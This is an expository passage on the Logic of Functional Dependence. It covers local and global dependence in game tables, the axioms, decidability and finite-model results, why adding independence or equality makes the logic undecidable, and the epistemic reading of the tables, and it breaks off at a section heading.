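The formula 𝔼_X φ abbreviates ¬𝔻_X ¬φ. It is true at s when φ is true at at least one row that agrees with s on X. To evaluate 𝔻_X or 𝔼_X, we hold the choices of X fixed and let the other players' choices vary as far as the table allows.

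Here are five formulas at the three rows of Ann and Bob's table.

| Formula | LL | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝔻_Ann L(Bob) | true | false | false |
| 𝔻_Bob R(Ann) | false | false | true |
| 𝔻_∅ (R(Bob) → R(Ann)) | true | true | true |
| 𝔼_Bob 𝔼_Ann R(Bob) | true | true | true |
| 𝔼_Ann 𝔼_Bob R(Bob) | false | true | true |

In the chair example, Ann sits if she plays L and Bob sits if he plays R. The first formula is true at LL because Bob stands in every admissible profile in which Ann sits. The third formula is true at every admissible profile because Ann stands whenever Bob sits.

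The last two formulas differ only in the order of the modalities, but they have different truth values at LL, where Ann has the chair. The formula 𝔼_Bob 𝔼_Ann R(Bob) is true there. We first hold Bob's choice fixed while Ann's changes, which takes us to RL, and then hold Ann's choice fixed while Bob's changes, which takes us to RR, where Bob sits. The formula 𝔼_Ann 𝔼_Bob R(Bob) is false at LL because Bob's choice would have to change while Ann is still sitting, and LR is not admissible. The order would make no difference in a full model.

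Whether a formula is true at a row depends only on the choices of its *free* players. The free players of P(x₁, …, xₙ) are x₁, …, xₙ. The free players of D_X y and 𝔻_X φ are those in X, even if φ mentions others. ¬φ has the same free players as φ, and the free players of φ ∧ ψ are those of φ together with those of ψ. For example, D_Ann Bob has the same truth value at RL as at RR, because Ann makes the same choice in both rows. Baltag and van Benthem call this property *locality*, and one of the axioms below relies on it.

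### Global dependence and partial functions

Any two rows agree on the empty set of players, so 𝔻_∅ ranges over the whole table. LFD can therefore define global dependence as 𝔻_∅ D_X y. If the rows are the Nash equilibria of a game that has at least one, 𝔻_∅ D_X Y is true exactly when X ▷ Y is, where D_X Y means that D_X y holds for each y in Y. In a game without equilibria, such as Matching Pennies, every ▷ claim is true, but there is no row at which to evaluate an LFD formula.

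Global dependence gives a function from X's choices to y's, while local dependence gives a *partial* function, which may be undefined for some inputs. For each combination of choices u that X makes in some row, if y makes the same choice in every row where X chooses u, let F(u) be that choice. Otherwise F(u) is undefined. Then D_X y is true at a row exactly when F is defined for X's choices there, and the dependence is global exactly when F is defined for every u that X chooses in some row.

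For Ann and Bob, the function from Ann's choices to Bob's maps L to L and is undefined at R. The function from Bob's choices to Ann's maps R to R and is undefined at L. Both functions describe value dependence, so F is not necessarily a strategy that y follows.

### The laws

The proof system adds seven laws to ordinary propositional logic. In the table, "X's choices guarantee φ" means that φ is true in every admissible profile where the players in X choose as they do now.

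| Law | Formula | Meaning in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | D_X x, if x is in X | A group's choices fix the choice of each of its members. |
| Transitivity | (D_X Y ∧ D_Y Z) → D_X Z | If X's choices fix Y's and Y's fix Z's, X's fix Z's. |
| Transfer | (D_X Y ∧ 𝔻_Y φ) → 𝔻_X φ | If X's choices fix Y's, they guarantee whatever Y's choices guarantee. |
| Elimination | 𝔻_X φ → φ | Whatever X's choices guarantee is true now. |
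| Introduction | φ → 𝔻_X φ, if all free players of φ are in X | X's choices guarantee every truth that depends on them alone. |
| Distribution | 𝔻_X (φ → ψ) → (𝔻_X φ → 𝔻_X ψ) | If X's choices guarantee a conditional and its "if" part, they guarantee its "then" part. |
| Necessitation | From a theorem φ, infer 𝔻_X φ | A law of the logic is true whatever anyone chooses. |

Introduction has several useful special cases. If X's choices guarantee φ, they also guarantee that they guarantee it, and if they do not guarantee φ, they guarantee that they do not. Together with Elimination, Distribution and Necessitation, these two principles give S5, the standard modal logic of equivalence relations. Another special case is D_X y → 𝔻_X D_X y, which means that if y depends on X at one row, it also does so at every row with the same values for X.

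Transfer connects the atoms with the modality. At LL, Bob chooses L, so Introduction gives 𝔻_Bob L(Bob). Ann's choice determines Bob's choice at LL, so Transfer gives 𝔻_Ann L(Bob), the first entry in the table of five formulas.

The laws concern local dependence, but Armstrong's axioms for global dependence follow from them. Here is a proof of his transitivity axiom.

1. D_X Y → (D_Y Z → D_X Z). This is Transitivity, rearranged by propositional logic.
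2. 𝔻_∅ (D_X Y → (D_Y Z → D_X Z)). Necessitation, from line 1.
3. 𝔻_∅ D_X Y → 𝔻_∅ (D_Y Z → D_X Z). Distribution, from line 2.
4. 𝔻_∅ (D_Y Z → D_X Z) → (𝔻_∅ D_Y Z → 𝔻_∅ D_X Z). Distribution again.
5. 𝔻_∅ D_X Y → (𝔻_∅ D_Y Z → 𝔻_∅ D_X Z). Propositional logic, from lines 3 and 4.

By line 5, if X globally determines Y and Y globally determines Z, then X globally determines Z. Reflexivity follows from Projection and Necessitation, and augmentation takes a few more lines to derive.

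Baltag and van Benthem also show how little the dependences at one row constrain those at another. Suppose several patterns of dependence each obey Projection and Transitivity. If they agree about which players never vary their choice, there is a table whose rows have exactly these patterns of local dependence.

The construction may need many options per player, and additional laws hold when the number of options is limited. For example, when every player has at most two options, if x globally determines y and y globally determines z, then y globally determines x or z globally determines y. In 2021, Baltag and van Benthem asked for complete axioms for each fixed number of options, and for tables in which the same dependences hold in every row, such as the table of the Stag Hunt's two equilibria.

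### Profiles as linked states

In modal logic, the box formula □φ is true at a state when φ is true at every state linked to it. LFD fits this format if we treat each profile as a state and link two profiles *for X* when they agree on X. Then 𝔻_X is the box operator for these links, and D_X y is true at a profile when every profile linked to it for X is also linked to it for y.

Ann and Bob's three profiles form a chain. LL and RL are linked for Bob, because he chooses L in both, and RL and RR are linked for Ann. LL's only link for Ann is to itself. This is also a link for Bob, so D_Ann Bob is true at LL.

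We can also go from links back to choices. We start with any set of states and, for each player, a division of the states into classes. Two states have a link for a player when they are in the same class, and a link for a group when they have one for each member. We then take each player's choice at a state to be the class that contains it, labelled with the player's name. The resulting table makes the same LFD formulas true, provided that each predicate has the same truth value at any two states with a link for the players it mentions. The truth of LFD formulas therefore depends on which profiles agree for which players and which predicates hold, not on the identity of the choices. Epistemic logic uses the same kind of links to represent which states a player cannot tell apart.

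In the table built this way, no two players share an option, since every option carries a player's name. We can relabel any table in this way without changing the truth of any LFD formula, so no LFD formula means "Ann and Bob choose the same option".

### How to decide whether a formula is valid

A formula is valid when its negation is not true at any row of any table, so we can decide validity if we have a procedure that determines whether a given formula φ is true at some row of some table. There are infinitely many tables, but Baltag and van Benthem show that the procedure needs only a finite amount of information about a table.

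For a given φ, only finitely many formulas matter, namely φ, its subformulas, every dependence atom between players mentioned in φ, and the negations of all these. A *type* is a set of such formulas that could be the complete list of those true at some row. It contains exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ, it contains ψ ∧ χ exactly when it contains both ψ and χ, it contains ψ whenever it contains 𝔻_X ψ, and its dependence atoms satisfy Projection and Transitivity. A *type model* is a set of types that meets two conditions.

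- If a type contains 𝔼_X ψ, some type in the set contains ψ and agrees with it on every formula whose free players X determines.
- All the types agree on the formulas whose free players never vary their choices.

We can get a type model from any table by listing the type of each row. Turning any type model into a table is harder. The construction starts with one row and repeatedly adds new ones. Each step goes from a row to a new row whose type agrees with the first row's type in the way the first condition describes, for some group X. The players in X keep their choices in the new row, as do all players whose choices X fixes according to the type. Everyone else gets an option that no earlier row contains.

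Suppose, for instance, that according to every type Ann's choice fixes Bob's, but Bob's does not fix Ann's. We start with the row (a₀, b₀). A step that keeps Bob's choice gives Ann a new one, so it adds the row (a₁, b₀), which shows that Bob's choice does not fix Ann's. A step that keeps Ann's choice must also keep Bob's, so it returns to (a₀, b₀) and cannot produce a counterexample to D_Ann Bob.

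Baltag and van Benthem prove that a formula is true at a row of the finished table exactly when it belongs to the type from which that row came. So φ is true somewhere if and only if it belongs to a type in some type model. There are only finitely many sets of types for φ, so a computer can decide whether φ is true somewhere by checking them all. They use the same construction to prove that the axioms are complete. The largest sets of relevant formulas consistent with the axioms form type models, so every formula consistent with the axioms is true somewhere.

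### Finite tables

The steps in this construction can go on forever, so the table may have infinitely many rows. Baltag and van Benthem left open whether a finite table is always enough. Koudijs (2021) proved in *Finite Model Property and Bisimulation for LFD* that any LFD description true of some game table is also true of one with finitely many players and options.

The proof cuts the infinite table down and then repairs the damage.

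1. Keep only the rows that are at most two steps from the starting row. This leaves a finite table, but the rows at its edge have lost the neighbours that made some of their formulas true.
2. Add a new predicate for each dependence atom to record where it was true before the cut.
3. For each edge row, find a row one step from the start with the same type. Replacing the choices in the edge row by those in its twin gives a *partial symmetry*, which preserves all the predicates among those choices.
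4. Apply a theorem by Herwig, under which a finite structure with partial symmetries is always part of a larger finite structure where each of them extends to a symmetry of the whole. An edge row then has the same surroundings as its twin, including the neighbours it had lost.

The enlargement could break a dependence if it made two rows agree by accident. A further condition in Herwig's theorem rules this out by ensuring that the new symmetries match old choices only where the original partial symmetries require it.

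To show that the finite table satisfies the same formulas as the infinite one, Koudijs uses a *bisimulation*, which pairs rows of one table with rows of another. Paired rows must satisfy the same atoms, including the dependence atoms. Also, if one row of a pair agrees on X with some other row of its table, then its partner must agree on X with some row of the other table, and these two rows must also be paired. Paired rows satisfy the same LFD formulas, since every move between rows that a modality involves has a match in the other table. Koudijs's own definition is equivalent but requires fewer checks.

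Conversely, Grädel and Pützstück (2021) proved in *Logics of Dependence and Independence* that LFD can express every first-order property of rows that bisimulations preserve. If a bisimulation pairs two rows and a property holds of only one of them, LFD cannot express that property.

### The guarded fragment and the cost of a decision

LFD translates into first-order logic. For three players a, b and c, let A be a predicate that is true of the admissible profiles. Then 𝔻_a φ becomes "for all b and c, if A(a, b, c), then φ". The atom A(a, b, c) is a *guard*, meaning that it restricts the quantifiers and contains every free variable of the formula after it. First-order logic is undecidable, but its *guarded fragment*, in which every quantifier has a guard, is decidable.

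The dependence atoms do not fit this pattern. D_a b becomes "for all b′ and c′, if A(a, b′, c′), then b′ = b", which compares the new b′ with the current b, and b does not occur in the guard. In *Local Dependence and Guarding*, van Benthem, ten Cate and Koudijs (2022) still translate all of LFD by replacing each dependence atom with a new predicate and adding guarded sentences that make the new predicates obey Projection, Transitivity and Transfer. The translation is satisfiable exactly when the original formula is.

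The new predicates only have to follow the laws, and need not express real dependence in every first-order model. This is enough because a first-order model of the translation produces a type model, which the construction above turns into a table with real dependences. The translation therefore preserves satisfiability, but not truth in each particular model.

Translating guarded formulas into LFD requires more than replacing variables with players, because bound variables are interchangeable and players are not. "Something is P, and nothing is P" is a contradiction, whichever letters we use for the variables. But 𝔼_∅ P(Ann) ∧ ¬𝔼_∅ P(Bob) is true in some tables, since Ann may sometimes choose an option with the property P while Bob never does. Van Benthem and colleagues therefore translate "something is P" as "Ann's choice is P in some row, or Bob's is", with one alternative for every player.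 If no predicate has more places than there are players, every guarded formula has an LFD counterpart without dependence atoms that is satisfiable exactly when the original formula is.

The two translations show how hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true, a question Baltag and van Benthem had also left open. If the set of players is fixed, the problem is complete for exponential time, meaning that it can be solved in time exponential in the length of the formula and that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it. If the players are part of the input, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

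The modalities, not the dependence atoms, make the problem hard. With them, a formula can describe a long chain of profiles, each reached from the previous one by changing some players' choices. The exponential lower bound already holds for two players without dependence atoms, even when each predicate describes only one player's choice. By comparison, working out what follows from a list of global dependences takes only a few passes through the list.

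LFD also keeps the *interpolation* property of first-order logic. If a claim about Ann and Bob implies a claim about Bob and Carol, then there is an intermediate claim that mentions only Bob, follows from the first claim and implies the second. Baltag and van Benthem proved this by analysing the form of LFD proofs, and van Benthem and colleagues gave a second proof that the intermediate claim needs only the shared predicates.

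### Adding equality

LFD remains decidable if we add function symbols, which let us state that f(Ann), some function of Ann's choice, fixes Bob's choice. But we still can't state that Bob's choice equals f(Ann), or that Ann and Bob choose the same option, without equality atoms such as Ann = Bob.

Baltag and van Benthem asked whether LFD with equality is decidable, and Grädel and Pützstück proved that it is not. They translate every first-order sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for all z, φ(x, y, z)" into LFD with equality. No procedure can determine whether an arbitrary sentence of this form can be true, even if φ contains just one two-place predicate and some one-place ones, so no procedure can decide LFD with equality.

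The translation uses four players. Ann, Bob and Carol play the roles of x, y and z, and Dan provides temporary storage. The LFD formula states that φ is true in every row, that Ann's choice globally determines Bob's, and that six copying rules hold. One of these rules, 𝔻_∅ 𝔼_{Ann, Carol} (Ann = Dan), requires that for every row there is a row in which Ann and Carol choose as before and Dan makes the same choice as Ann. LFD without equality cannot express such a rule, since there we can always relabel the options so that no two players share any. The undecidability proof needs both the copying rules and the dependence of Bob's choice on Ann's, because Grädel and Pützstück also show that LFD with equality but without dependence atoms is decidable.

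Pick any row and call Ann's choice in it 0. Call Bob's choice there 1. The copying rules allow Ann to choose 1 as well, in some other row, and we call Bob's choice in that row 2, and so on. Ann's choice n thus always comes with Bob's choice n + 1. (Two numbers may turn out to name the same option, which does no harm.) The rules then force every combination of numbers for Ann and Carol to occur. This is how they get from a row with 0 for Ann and 1 for Carol to a row with 0 for Ann and 2 for Carol:

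| Step | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | any |
| Dan copies Ann, while Ann and Carol stay fixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann copies Carol, while Carol and Dan stay fixed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol copies Bob, while Bob and Dan stay fixed | any | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ann copies Dan, while Carol and Dan stay fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Similar steps raise Ann's number while Carol's stays the same. Since φ is true in every row, it holds of n, n + 1 and m for all numbers n and m. This makes the first-order sentence true, taking y to be n + 1 when x is n. Conversely, any model of the sentence gives a table that satisfies the rules.

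The logic stays undecidable if we consider only finite tables. A computer can still evaluate any formula in the table of a particular game. If we fix the numbers of players and options, it can also check every table, because there are only finitely many. Undecidability becomes a problem for claims about games of every size.

### Dependence under a condition

Sometimes we want to know whether X's choices fix y's choice among the rows where some condition φ holds, for example after an agreement has ruled out the other rows. Baltag and van Benthem write this as D^φ_X y. This formula is true at a row s when every row that satisfies φ and agrees with s on X also agrees with s on y.

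LFD can express the modality under a condition, because 𝔻_X (φ → ψ) is true exactly when ψ is true in all the rows that satisfy φ and agree with the current one on X. It can also express dependence under the condition that the players in Z keep their current choices. If we keep only the rows that agree with the current one on Z, then X's choices fix y's in the smaller table exactly when D_{X∪Z} y is true in the original one. But LFD cannot express dependence under an arbitrary condition.

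Baltag and van Benthem show this with two tables, which we can read as small games. In the first game, Ann has only option 0, while Bob chooses between option 0, which earns him 1, and option 1, which earns him nothing. The second game adds an option 2 for Bob, which also earns him 1. The predicate E marks the equilibria.

| Row | Ann | Bob | E | In the first game | In the second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
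| s | 0 | 0 | true | yes | yes |
| t | 0 | 1 | false | yes | yes |
| u | 0 | 2 | true | no | yes |

In the first game, s is the only equilibrium, so D^E_Ann Bob is true at s. In the second game it is false at s, because u is also an equilibrium and Bob chooses differently there. Pairing s in the first game with both s and u in the second, and t with t, gives a bisimulation. In every row of both games, Bob's choice determines Ann's but Ann's does not determine Bob's. E has the same truth value in paired rows, and every move between rows in one game has a match in the other. So s satisfies the same LFD formulas in both games, and no LFD formula is equivalent to D^E_Ann Bob.

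The example also shows that LFD cannot express ▷ when the table contains all the profiles of a game and E marks the equilibria. In that case, X ▷ Y amounts to 𝔻_∅ (E → D^E_X Y), where D^E_X Y means that D^E_X y holds for each y in Y. When X is Ann and Y is Bob, this formula is true in the first game and false in the second, so no LFD formula is equivalent to it. LFD can express ▷ only if we first delete the profiles that are not equilibria.

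Conditional dependence still has a first-order truth condition, so a computer can enumerate the valid formulas of the extended logic. In 2021, Baltag and van Benthem asked for an explicit set of axioms and asked whether the logic is decidable.

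## Adding independence and why the logic becomes undecidable

LFD has atoms for dependence but none for independence, and negating a dependence atom does not express independence. For example, if Ann and Bob each take a different one of three seats, ¬D_Ann Bob is true in every row, although Ann's choice always rules out one seat for Bob. Baltag and van Benthem therefore add the atom I_X Y to the language, which makes the logic undecidable.

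### What Y can still do

For a row s and sets of players X and Y, let Inf_s(X, Y) be the set of combinations of choices that Y makes in the rows that agree with s on X. All rows agree on the empty set, so Inf_s(∅, Y) contains everything Y does anywhere in the table. The atom I_X Y is true at s when

Inf_s(X, Y) = Inf_s(∅, Y).

If Ann has seat 1 of the three, Inf_s(Ann, Bob) is {2, 3} and Inf_s(∅, Bob) is {1, 2, 3}, so I_Ann Bob is false. D_Ann Bob is false too, because it requires Inf_s(Ann, Bob) to have exactly one member.

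The conditional version, I_X Y | Z, is true at s when

Inf_s(X ∪ Z, Y) = Inf_s(Z, Y).

The formula I_X Y | Z means that once Z's choices are fixed, X's choices rule out nothing more for Y. If Ann and Bob both wear whatever colour Carol announces, Ann's colour determines Bob's, so their choices are not independent. But I_Ann Bob | Carol is true, because Carol's announcement already determines Bob's colour.

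Like conditional interchangeability, conditional independence can express dependence:

D_X Y ↔ I_Y Y | X.

The right-hand side requires Inf_s(X ∪ Y, Y) = Inf_s(X, Y). The first set contains only Y's current choices, so the equation holds exactly when X's choices rule out any other choices by Y.

Some laws connect the two kinds of atom. For example, if Ann's choice fixes Carol's and rules out none of Bob's choices, then Carol's choice rules out none of Bob's choices either. Every row that agrees with s on Ann also agrees with s on Carol, so Inf_s(Ann, Bob) is contained in Inf_s(Carol, Bob), which is contained in Inf_s(∅, Bob). The first and last sets are equal because Ann's choice rules out none of Bob's, so all three are equal.

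### Independence at every row

Global independence, 𝔻_∅ I_X Y, is symmetric for groups, as it is for two players. Let u be any combination of choices that X makes somewhere in the table, and v any combination that Y makes somewhere. I_X Y is true in every row, including one where X chooses u, so some row contains both u and v. The joint choices of X and Y therefore form a full product, a condition that treats X and Y alike.

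### Filling a three-player table

Two independence atoms are enough to force every combination of three players' choices to occur:

𝔻_∅ (I_Ann Bob ∧ I_{Ann, Bob} Carol).

The first atom means that every pair of choices for Ann and Bob occurs, and the second means that each of these pairs occurs with every choice of Carol's. The second atom has to take Ann and Bob as a group because, in the parity game, any two players are independent of each other, yet only four of the eight combinations are equilibria.

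In a full table, the modalities of LFD behave like the quantifiers of first-order logic. Let Ann play the role of the variable x, Bob of y and Carol of z. The formula 𝔼_{Bob, Carol} φ keeps Bob's and Carol's choices fixed and lets Ann's vary. If every combination occurs, Ann's choice can change to any of her options, so the formula means "there is an x such that φ". The sentence "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)" becomes

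𝔻_{Bob, Carol} 𝔼_{Ann, Carol} P(Ann, Bob).

This correspondence fails when a table has gaps. In the three-row table for Ann and Bob, 𝔼_Bob L(Ann) is false at RR even though Ann plays L in another row, because no row has her playing L while Bob plays R.

Baltag and van Benthem use the correspondence to prove undecidability. They translate a first-order sentence with three variables into an LFD formula, quantifier by quantifier, and add the formula that fills the table. The resulting formula is true at some row of some table exactly when the original sentence can be true with each variable ranging over its own domain. No procedure can determine this for every three-variable sentence, so LFD with independence atoms is undecidable, even for three players. LFD therefore cannot define independence. If it could, we could replace the independence atoms with their definitions and apply the decision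 procedure for LFD.

The undecidability argument needs the third player, because with two players the whole extended language translates into first-order logic with two variables and the quantifier "there is exactly one", which is decidable. D_Ann Bob becomes "there is exactly one y with A(x, y)", where A is true of the admissible profiles. I_Ann Bob becomes "for every y, if A(x, y) for some x, then A(x, y) for the current x".

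### How a full table can hold a tiling

A *tiling problem* shows why full tables are so hard to reason about. Suppose we have a finite list of types of square tile with coloured edges, and unlimited copies of each type. The problem is to decide whether the tiles can cover an endless grid, without being rotated, so that touching edges always have the same colour. Robert Berger proved in the 1960s that no procedure can decide this for every list.

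We can turn any list of tiles into a formula about three players. Ann chooses a column of the grid and Carol chooses a height, so together they pick out a cell. For each tile type i, the predicate T_i(Ann, Carol) means that their cell has a tile of type i. A rule about touching tiles has to compare two columns, and Ann can choose only one, so Bob chooses a second. U_i(Bob, Carol) means that the cell at Bob's column and Carol's height has a tile of type i. Same(Ann, Bob) means the two columns are the same, and Next(Ann, Bob) means Bob's is immediately to the right of Ann's. The formula requires the following at every admissible profile.

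1. Exactly one T_i and exactly one U_i are true.
2. 𝔼_{Ann, Carol} Next(Ann, Bob): Bob has an option for the column to the right of Ann's.
3. 𝔼_{Bob, Carol} Same(Ann, Bob): Ann has an option for the column that Bob is in.
4. If Same(Ann, Bob), then the T-tile and the U-tile have the same type.
5. If Next(Ann, Bob), then the right edge of the T-tile has the same colour as the left edge of the U-tile.

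For any column among Ann's options, condition 2 ensures that the next column is among Bob's options, and condition 3 ensures that it is also among Ann's. Repeating this gives an endless series of columns. Heights work the same way, with a further set of predicates in which Bob's choice stands for a second height. If all combinations of column and height occur, a table that makes the formula true describes a tiling. Conversely, any tiling gives such a table, in which each player chooses from 0, 1, 2 and so on.

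Condition 5 compares two neighbouring tiles only at a profile where Ann is in one column, Bob is in the next and Carol is at the right height. If that profile is missing, the colours may clash without making the formula false. The two independence atoms guarantee that the profile exists.

The decision procedure for LFD works only because tables may leave out some profiles. Its construction keeps giving players new options, and independence would require each new option to occur with everything the other players do. Baltag and van Benthem note that a procedure can also find a type model for ordinary first-order formulas and use the same construction to turn it into a table. But no procedure can determine whether some full table fits a given type model.

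### Commutation and Stepwise

Instead of adding atoms to the language, we can add axioms that restrict which tables count. Baltag and van Benthem study two, both of which hold in full models:

- *Commutation*: 𝔼_X 𝔼_Y φ → 𝔼_Y 𝔼_X φ.
- *Stepwise*: 𝔼_{X∩Y} φ → 𝔼_X 𝔼_Y φ.

Commutation always holds in first-order logic, because "there is an x and there is a y" means the same in either order. For a table, it is a strong condition. Whenever s agrees with t on X and t agrees with u on Y, there must be a profile v that agrees with s on Y and with u on X. This v is the fourth corner of a square with s, t and u. In Ann and Bob's table the missing corner is LR, which is why the order of the modalities mattered at LL.

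A table can satisfy Commutation without being full. Suppose Ann and Bob are always in the same city, either Paris or Rome, and each picks any café there. The table then contains every pair of cafés in the same city and no other pairs. Commutation holds because if three corners of a square are in the table, they lie in the same city, so the fourth is in the table too. But the players are not independent, since Bob's city can be inferred from Ann's café. In general, a two-player table satisfies Commutation exactly when it splits into blocks that share no options and each contain every combination of their own options.

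Stepwise rules out the blocks. It requires that we can reach, in two steps, any profile that agrees with the current one on the players common to X and Y, first holding X fixed and then Y. If X is Ann and Y is Bob, they have no players in common, so we should be able to reach every profile from every other. But to go from both in Paris to both in Rome, we would have to pass through a profile with Ann in Paris and Bob in Rome, and there is none.

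Baltag and van Benthem prove that, for three players, Stepwise holds for every interpretation of the predicates exactly when the table is a full product. In a full product, if Ann chooses d in some profile, Bob chooses e in some profile, and Carol chooses f in some profile, then a single profile combines all three choices.

1. Ann shares no players with the group of Bob and Carol. So we can get from s to t by first holding Ann fixed and then holding Bob and Carol fixed. The profile in between has Ann at d and Bob at e.
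2. The group of Ann and Bob shares no players with Carol. So we can get from that profile to v by first holding Ann and Bob fixed and then holding Carol fixed. The profile in between has Ann at d, Bob at e and Carol at f.

Adding either axiom to LFD makes it undecidable. For Stepwise, the proof encodes three-variable first-order logic, as it did for the independence atoms. Commutation completes squares, though it does not fill the whole table. Starting from one path of profiles going right and another going up, the proof applies it repeatedly to add the missing corners, which produces a grid to tile.

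### What the usual assumption costs

With three or more players, the usual assumption that every combination of strategies is possible makes the general laws of the logic undecidable. Allowing some combinations to be impossible makes them decidable again. Van Benthem (2022) points out in *Venturing Further into Epistemic Topology* that independence makes practical computation easier, but the regular structure it creates can make the logical theory more complex. For example, if ten players have two options each and all combinations are possible, ten short lists describe all 1,024 profiles. The added complexity comes from the same regularity, which produces a grid that formulas can describe.

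The undecidability also depends on predicates that relate several players' choices. If each predicate described only one player's choice, a formula could not place a tile at a column and a height, and the logic of full tables would reduce to a decidable part of first-order logic. Pay-offs normally depend on what several players do, so a logic of games can hardly avoid such predicates.

Every theorem of LFD remains true of ordinary games, since a full table is still a table. But LFD cannot derive the extra laws of full tables, such as Commutation.

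### Axioms for both relations

LFD with independence atoms translates into first-order logic, so a computer can list its valid formulas one after another. Van Benthem counts it as axiomatizable in this sense, but in 2021 he and Baltag posed finding a readable set of axioms as an open problem. They also asked for axioms for the logic that combines only the atoms I_X Y with "not", "and" and "or", and asked whether that logic is decidable. The Geiger–Paz–Pearl axioms cover only global independence, and van Benthem still listed the decidability question as open in January 2022.

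Database theorists have studied a narrower question, which is whether a list of global dependences and independences implies another. Here it matters whether the table is finite. Suppose that, in a table with N rows,

- a and b are independent, and so are c and d;
- a and d together fix the other two players' choices, and so do b and c.

Let N be the number of rows and |a| the number of options that a uses. By independence, each combination of a's and b's choices appears in some row, so N ≥ |a||b|, and likewise N ≥ |c||d|. By dependence, no two rows have the same choices for a and d, so N ≤ |a||d|, and likewise N ≤ |b||c|. Multiplying gives N² ≤ |a||b||c||d| ≤ N², so all these inequalities are equalities. Each combination of a's and b's choices therefore appears in exactly one row, so a and b together determine c and d.

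This conclusion fails for infinite tables. A counterexample starts with the rows 0000 and 0011, where a and b each make the same choice in both rows but c and d do not. We then keep adding rows for the missing combinations of a and b, with new options for c and d, and for the missing combinations of c and d, with new options for a and b. No row repeats an earlier combination of a and d or of b and c, so all four assumptions hold in the resulting infinite table. LFD with independence atoms can express the whole example, so unlike LFD itself, it has formulas that are true in some infinite table but in no finite one.

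*On the Interaction of Functional and Inclusion Dependencies with Independence Atoms* (2021) shows that no finite set of axioms captures everything that follows from dependences and independences together in finite tables. If each dependence has a single player on the left, the same implications hold in finite and infinite tables, and a complete set of axioms exists. According to *The Implication Problem for Functional Dependencies and Variants of Marginal Distribution Equivalences* (2023), it was still unknown whether the implication problem is decidable for dependences with groups on the left.

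Conditional independence is harder still. *Independence Logic and Abstract Independence Relations* (2014) credits Parker and Parsaye-Ghomi with proving that its global form has no finite complete set of axioms, and Herrmann with proving that no procedure determines which conditional independences follow from others. Naumov and Nicholls, however, found an explicit infinite complete set of axioms. These results hold without modalities or predicates, so dropping those from the language would not restore decidability.

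A weaker notion of independence may avoid undecidability. Suppose that Ann chooses a real number and that we can measure it only approximately, though as precisely as we like. Bob's choice is then independent of Ann's if no measurement of hers rules out any choice for him. This can be true even when Ann's exact number determines Bob's. In 1904 Lebesgue described functions that take every value on every interval, however short. If Bob's number is such a function of Ann's, no approximation of hers rules out any value of his. *Knowability as Continuity* (2025) develops this notion and confirms that it is compatible with functional dependence, provided that the function is not continuous. Van Benthem suggested that such independence may be too weak to force a full product, in which case a logic of both relations could be decidable.

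## Knowing another player's choice and being free to choose

LFD's tables record which choices occur together, not what anyone knows. But logicians also use the truth condition of 𝔻_X for knowledge, so we can also read the tables as descriptions of what players know about each other's choices.

### What a group could work out

*Epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge, represents a player's information by the states that the player cannot tell apart. In a card game, for example, a state is a deal, and a player cannot distinguish deals that give them the same hand. Player a knows φ at a state s, written K_a φ, when φ is true at every state that a cannot distinguish from s. Indistinguishability is normally an equivalence relation, so knowledge obeys the laws of S5. Under these laws, whatever players know is true, and they know what they know and what they do not know.

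A group has *distributed knowledge* of φ when its members would know φ if they pooled their information. The group can rule out a state if any member can. Two states are therefore indistinguishable for the group only if they are indistinguishable for every member.

Suppose that all the players know the table, and that each knows their own choice but nothing more about the current row. Then Ann cannot tell two rows apart if and only if she makes the same choice in both. The players in a group X cannot jointly tell two rows apart if and only if each of them makes the same choice in both. So 𝔻_X φ is true exactly when X has distributed knowledge of φ, and the atom D_X y means that the players in X could jointly work out y's choice. Baltag and van Benthem also treat the variables themselves as agents, and then D_X y means that X together know at least as much as y.

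When three people occupy three seats, for example, any two of them could work out the third person's seat by talking to each other.

At LL in the chair example, Ann is sitting and knows that Bob is standing (he plays L). Bob does not know that she knows this, because he cannot rule out RL, where Ann is standing too and cannot tell whether he has the chair. So 𝔻_Ann L(Bob) is true at LL, while 𝔻_Bob 𝔻_Ann L(Bob) is false.

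### What a player can change

The rows a player cannot rule out usually differ from the rows the player could bring about, so van Benthem and colleagues give each player i two relations between rows.

- *Knowledge* connects two rows when i makes the same choice in both. It represents what i knows after deciding but before learning what the others chose.
- *Freedom* connects two rows when everyone except i makes the same choices in both. From the current row, it leads to the rows that i could reach by changing only their own choice.

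Let K_i φ mean that φ is true at every row connected to the current one by i's knowledge, and F_i φ that φ is true at every row connected to the current one by i's freedom. LFD can express both, since K_i is 𝔻_i and F_i is 𝔻 with all players except i as its subscript.

If Ann and Bob have a second chair, both can sit and LR becomes admissible, so we can compare a full game with one that has a gap. For each row, the table lists the rows that Ann's two relations connect to it, including the row itself.

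| Current row | Two chairs: Ann cannot rule out | Two chairs: Ann can reach | One chair: Ann cannot rule out | One chair: Ann can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | LL, LR | LL, RL | LL | LL, RL |
| LR | LL, LR | LR, RR | – | – |
| RL | RL, RR | LL, RL | RL, RR | LL, RL |
| RR | RL, RR | LR, RR | RL, RR | RR |

With two chairs, Ann never knows Bob's choice and can always change her own. With one chair, she knows Bob's choice at LL because she can infer it from her own. At RR she is not free to change her choice, because Bob has the chair and she cannot sit.

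In a two-player game, Ann's freedom relation is the same as Bob's knowledge relation, because both hold Bob's choice fixed. Her lack of freedom at RR is therefore the same fact as D_Bob Ann, which means Bob can tell she is standing. With more players, someone cannot change their choice alone exactly when the others could work out what it is by pooling their information. None of the three people in the seating example can change their choice alone, whereas in a full game every player with at least two options can.

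In full games, the two modalities obey the law

K_i F_i φ ↔ F_i K_i φ.

Both sides of the law K_i F_i φ ↔ F_i K_i φ mean that φ is true in the whole table, since we can reach any row by changing the others' choices and then i's, or the other way round. The law is an instance of Commutation. It fails when there is only one chair. At LL, K_Ann F_Ann L(Bob) is true, because Ann knows that Bob is standing and that he would still be standing if she got up. But F_Ann K_Ann L(Bob) is false, because if she got up, the row would be RL, and she would no longer know that he is standing. Van Benthem and colleagues note that without this law, the logic of the two relations is just S5 for several agents.

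### Revealing a choice

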